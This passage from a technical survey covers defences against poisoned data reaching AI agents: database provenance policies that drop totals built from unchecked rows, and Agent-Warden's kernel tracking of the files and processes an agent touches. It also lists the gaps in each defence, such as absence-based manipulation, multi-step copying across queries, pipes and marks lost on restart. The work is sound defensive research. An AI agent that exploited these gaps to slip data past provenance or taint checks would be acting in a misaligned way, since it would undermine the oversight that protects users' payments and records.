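If the agent keeps its invoices in a database, it may never fetch the untrusted row, because it can ask for a total that the database computes from many rows. A single label for the whole result would mark it untrusted if any of those rows were untrusted, but the database can determine which rows went into each line of the result.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose enforcing policies there, which they call *data flow control*. Suppose one table lists suppliers and another lists invoices, and the agent asks what the user owes each supplier:

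```
SELECT s.name, SUM(i.amount)
FROM suppliers s JOIN invoices i ON i.supplier = s.id
GROUP BY s.name
```

Acme is row a₁ in the supplier table and has two invoices, b₁ for $300 and b₂ for $900. Birch is row a₂ and has one invoice, b₃, for $150. The join first matches each invoice with its supplier, and the sum then merges the matches:

| Supplier | Total | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Acme | $1,200 | a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂ |
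| Birch | $150 | a₂ × b₃ |

The multiplication sign means that the database joined two rows, and the plus sign means that it merged alternatives. Now suppose that b₂ came from an email and nobody has checked it. Each table has a column called `sanitized`, which is false for new data until a check succeeds. This policy uses it:

```
POLICY OVER invoices
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
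```

The function `bool_and` returns true only if every contributing row passed the check. The database therefore removes Acme's total and keeps Birch's, even though the result doesn't include the `sanitized` column. The agent might then wrongly conclude that the user owes Acme nothing. A policy can avoid this by stopping the whole query instead.

A database may rearrange a query to run it faster. If it adds up the invoices before the join, Acme's provenance becomes a₁ × (b₁ + b₂). Summers and colleagues expand such expressions into the form in the table, so a policy has the same result however the database runs the query.

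Recording all this provenance can be slow. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), a later paper on the approach, it adds from 20% to 10,000 times the normal running time. The system avoids this overhead by rewriting the query. Here it would compute `bool_and(sanitized)` alongside the sum and then filter out the lines where the result is false. In Summers and colleagues' first test, with one simple policy, most queries took about as long as they did without the policy. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports almost no overhead on a standard set of queries in five database engines.

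These policies can also allow things that a join of labels would forbid. Under the join, an average of secret salaries is secret however many people it covers, but a data-flow policy can release the average if at least three people contributed to it and block it otherwise.

The provenance lists only the rows that contributed to a result, so it misses information that comes from a row's absence. If the agent asks for suppliers with no disputed invoices, an attacker who inserts a false dispute can remove Acme from the results, and the provenance of the remaining lines won't show why.

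The method also works on one query at a time. An agent might copy part of an invoice into another table on Monday and query that table on Tuesday. Summers and colleagues leave such sequences, and data that passes through other tools, to future research. Their default marks everything an agent writes as unchecked, which covers part of the gap but also marks data copied from a trusted row.

### Following files and processes

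Agents that write and run their own scripts can move data without a tool call for each step, so an interpreter like CaMeL's can't track those steps. For example, one script might save the account number to a temporary file, another might rename the file, and a third might read it hours later.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, record these steps in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to start a program or open a file. They use eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. Agent-Warden starts by marking the agent's own process and then applies four rules:

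- A process started by a marked process is marked.
- A file is marked when a marked process writes to it.
- A process is marked when it reads a marked file.
- When a marked process ends, the process that started it is marked.

Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the kernel's record of the file rather than to its name, so the mark survives renaming. In the main test, an agent's script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script on the same computer later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. The agent's application log, recorded with Langfuse, lacked the later steps because the monitoring script did not report to it. Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% on workloads that repeatedly created processes and files.

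A record of file access is much coarser than a record of values. If a script reads a file containing Acme's account number and then saves an unrelated shopping list, Agent-Warden marks the list, because the kernel records that one process read the first file and wrote the second but not which bytes it copied. A database server that keeps many tables in one file would have one mark for all of them. The fourth rule causes more over-tainting, since a parent process may ignore everything its child produced. In effect, each process has its own context label.

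The mark also differs from an integrity label because it shows only that something is connected to the agent's activity, not whether the data came from the user or a stranger. An investigator could use it to find every file that a hijacked agent may have affected, but it would not let a payment policy distinguish a trusted account number from a false one. Agent-Warden only observes and leaves blocking for future work.

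*AOHP* (2026), a modified version of Android for agents, attaches its marks to private values instead and keeps the marks when those values are copied, changed or combined. This gives a more precise record, but only for data that passes through AOHP's components.

Agent-Warden also misses data that programs exchange through pipes, network connections or shared memory. It keeps a file's mark only in memory, so restarting the computer on Monday night would erase the mark before Tuesday's payment. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks on disk with the files so that they survive a restart, but this would add runtime overhead.
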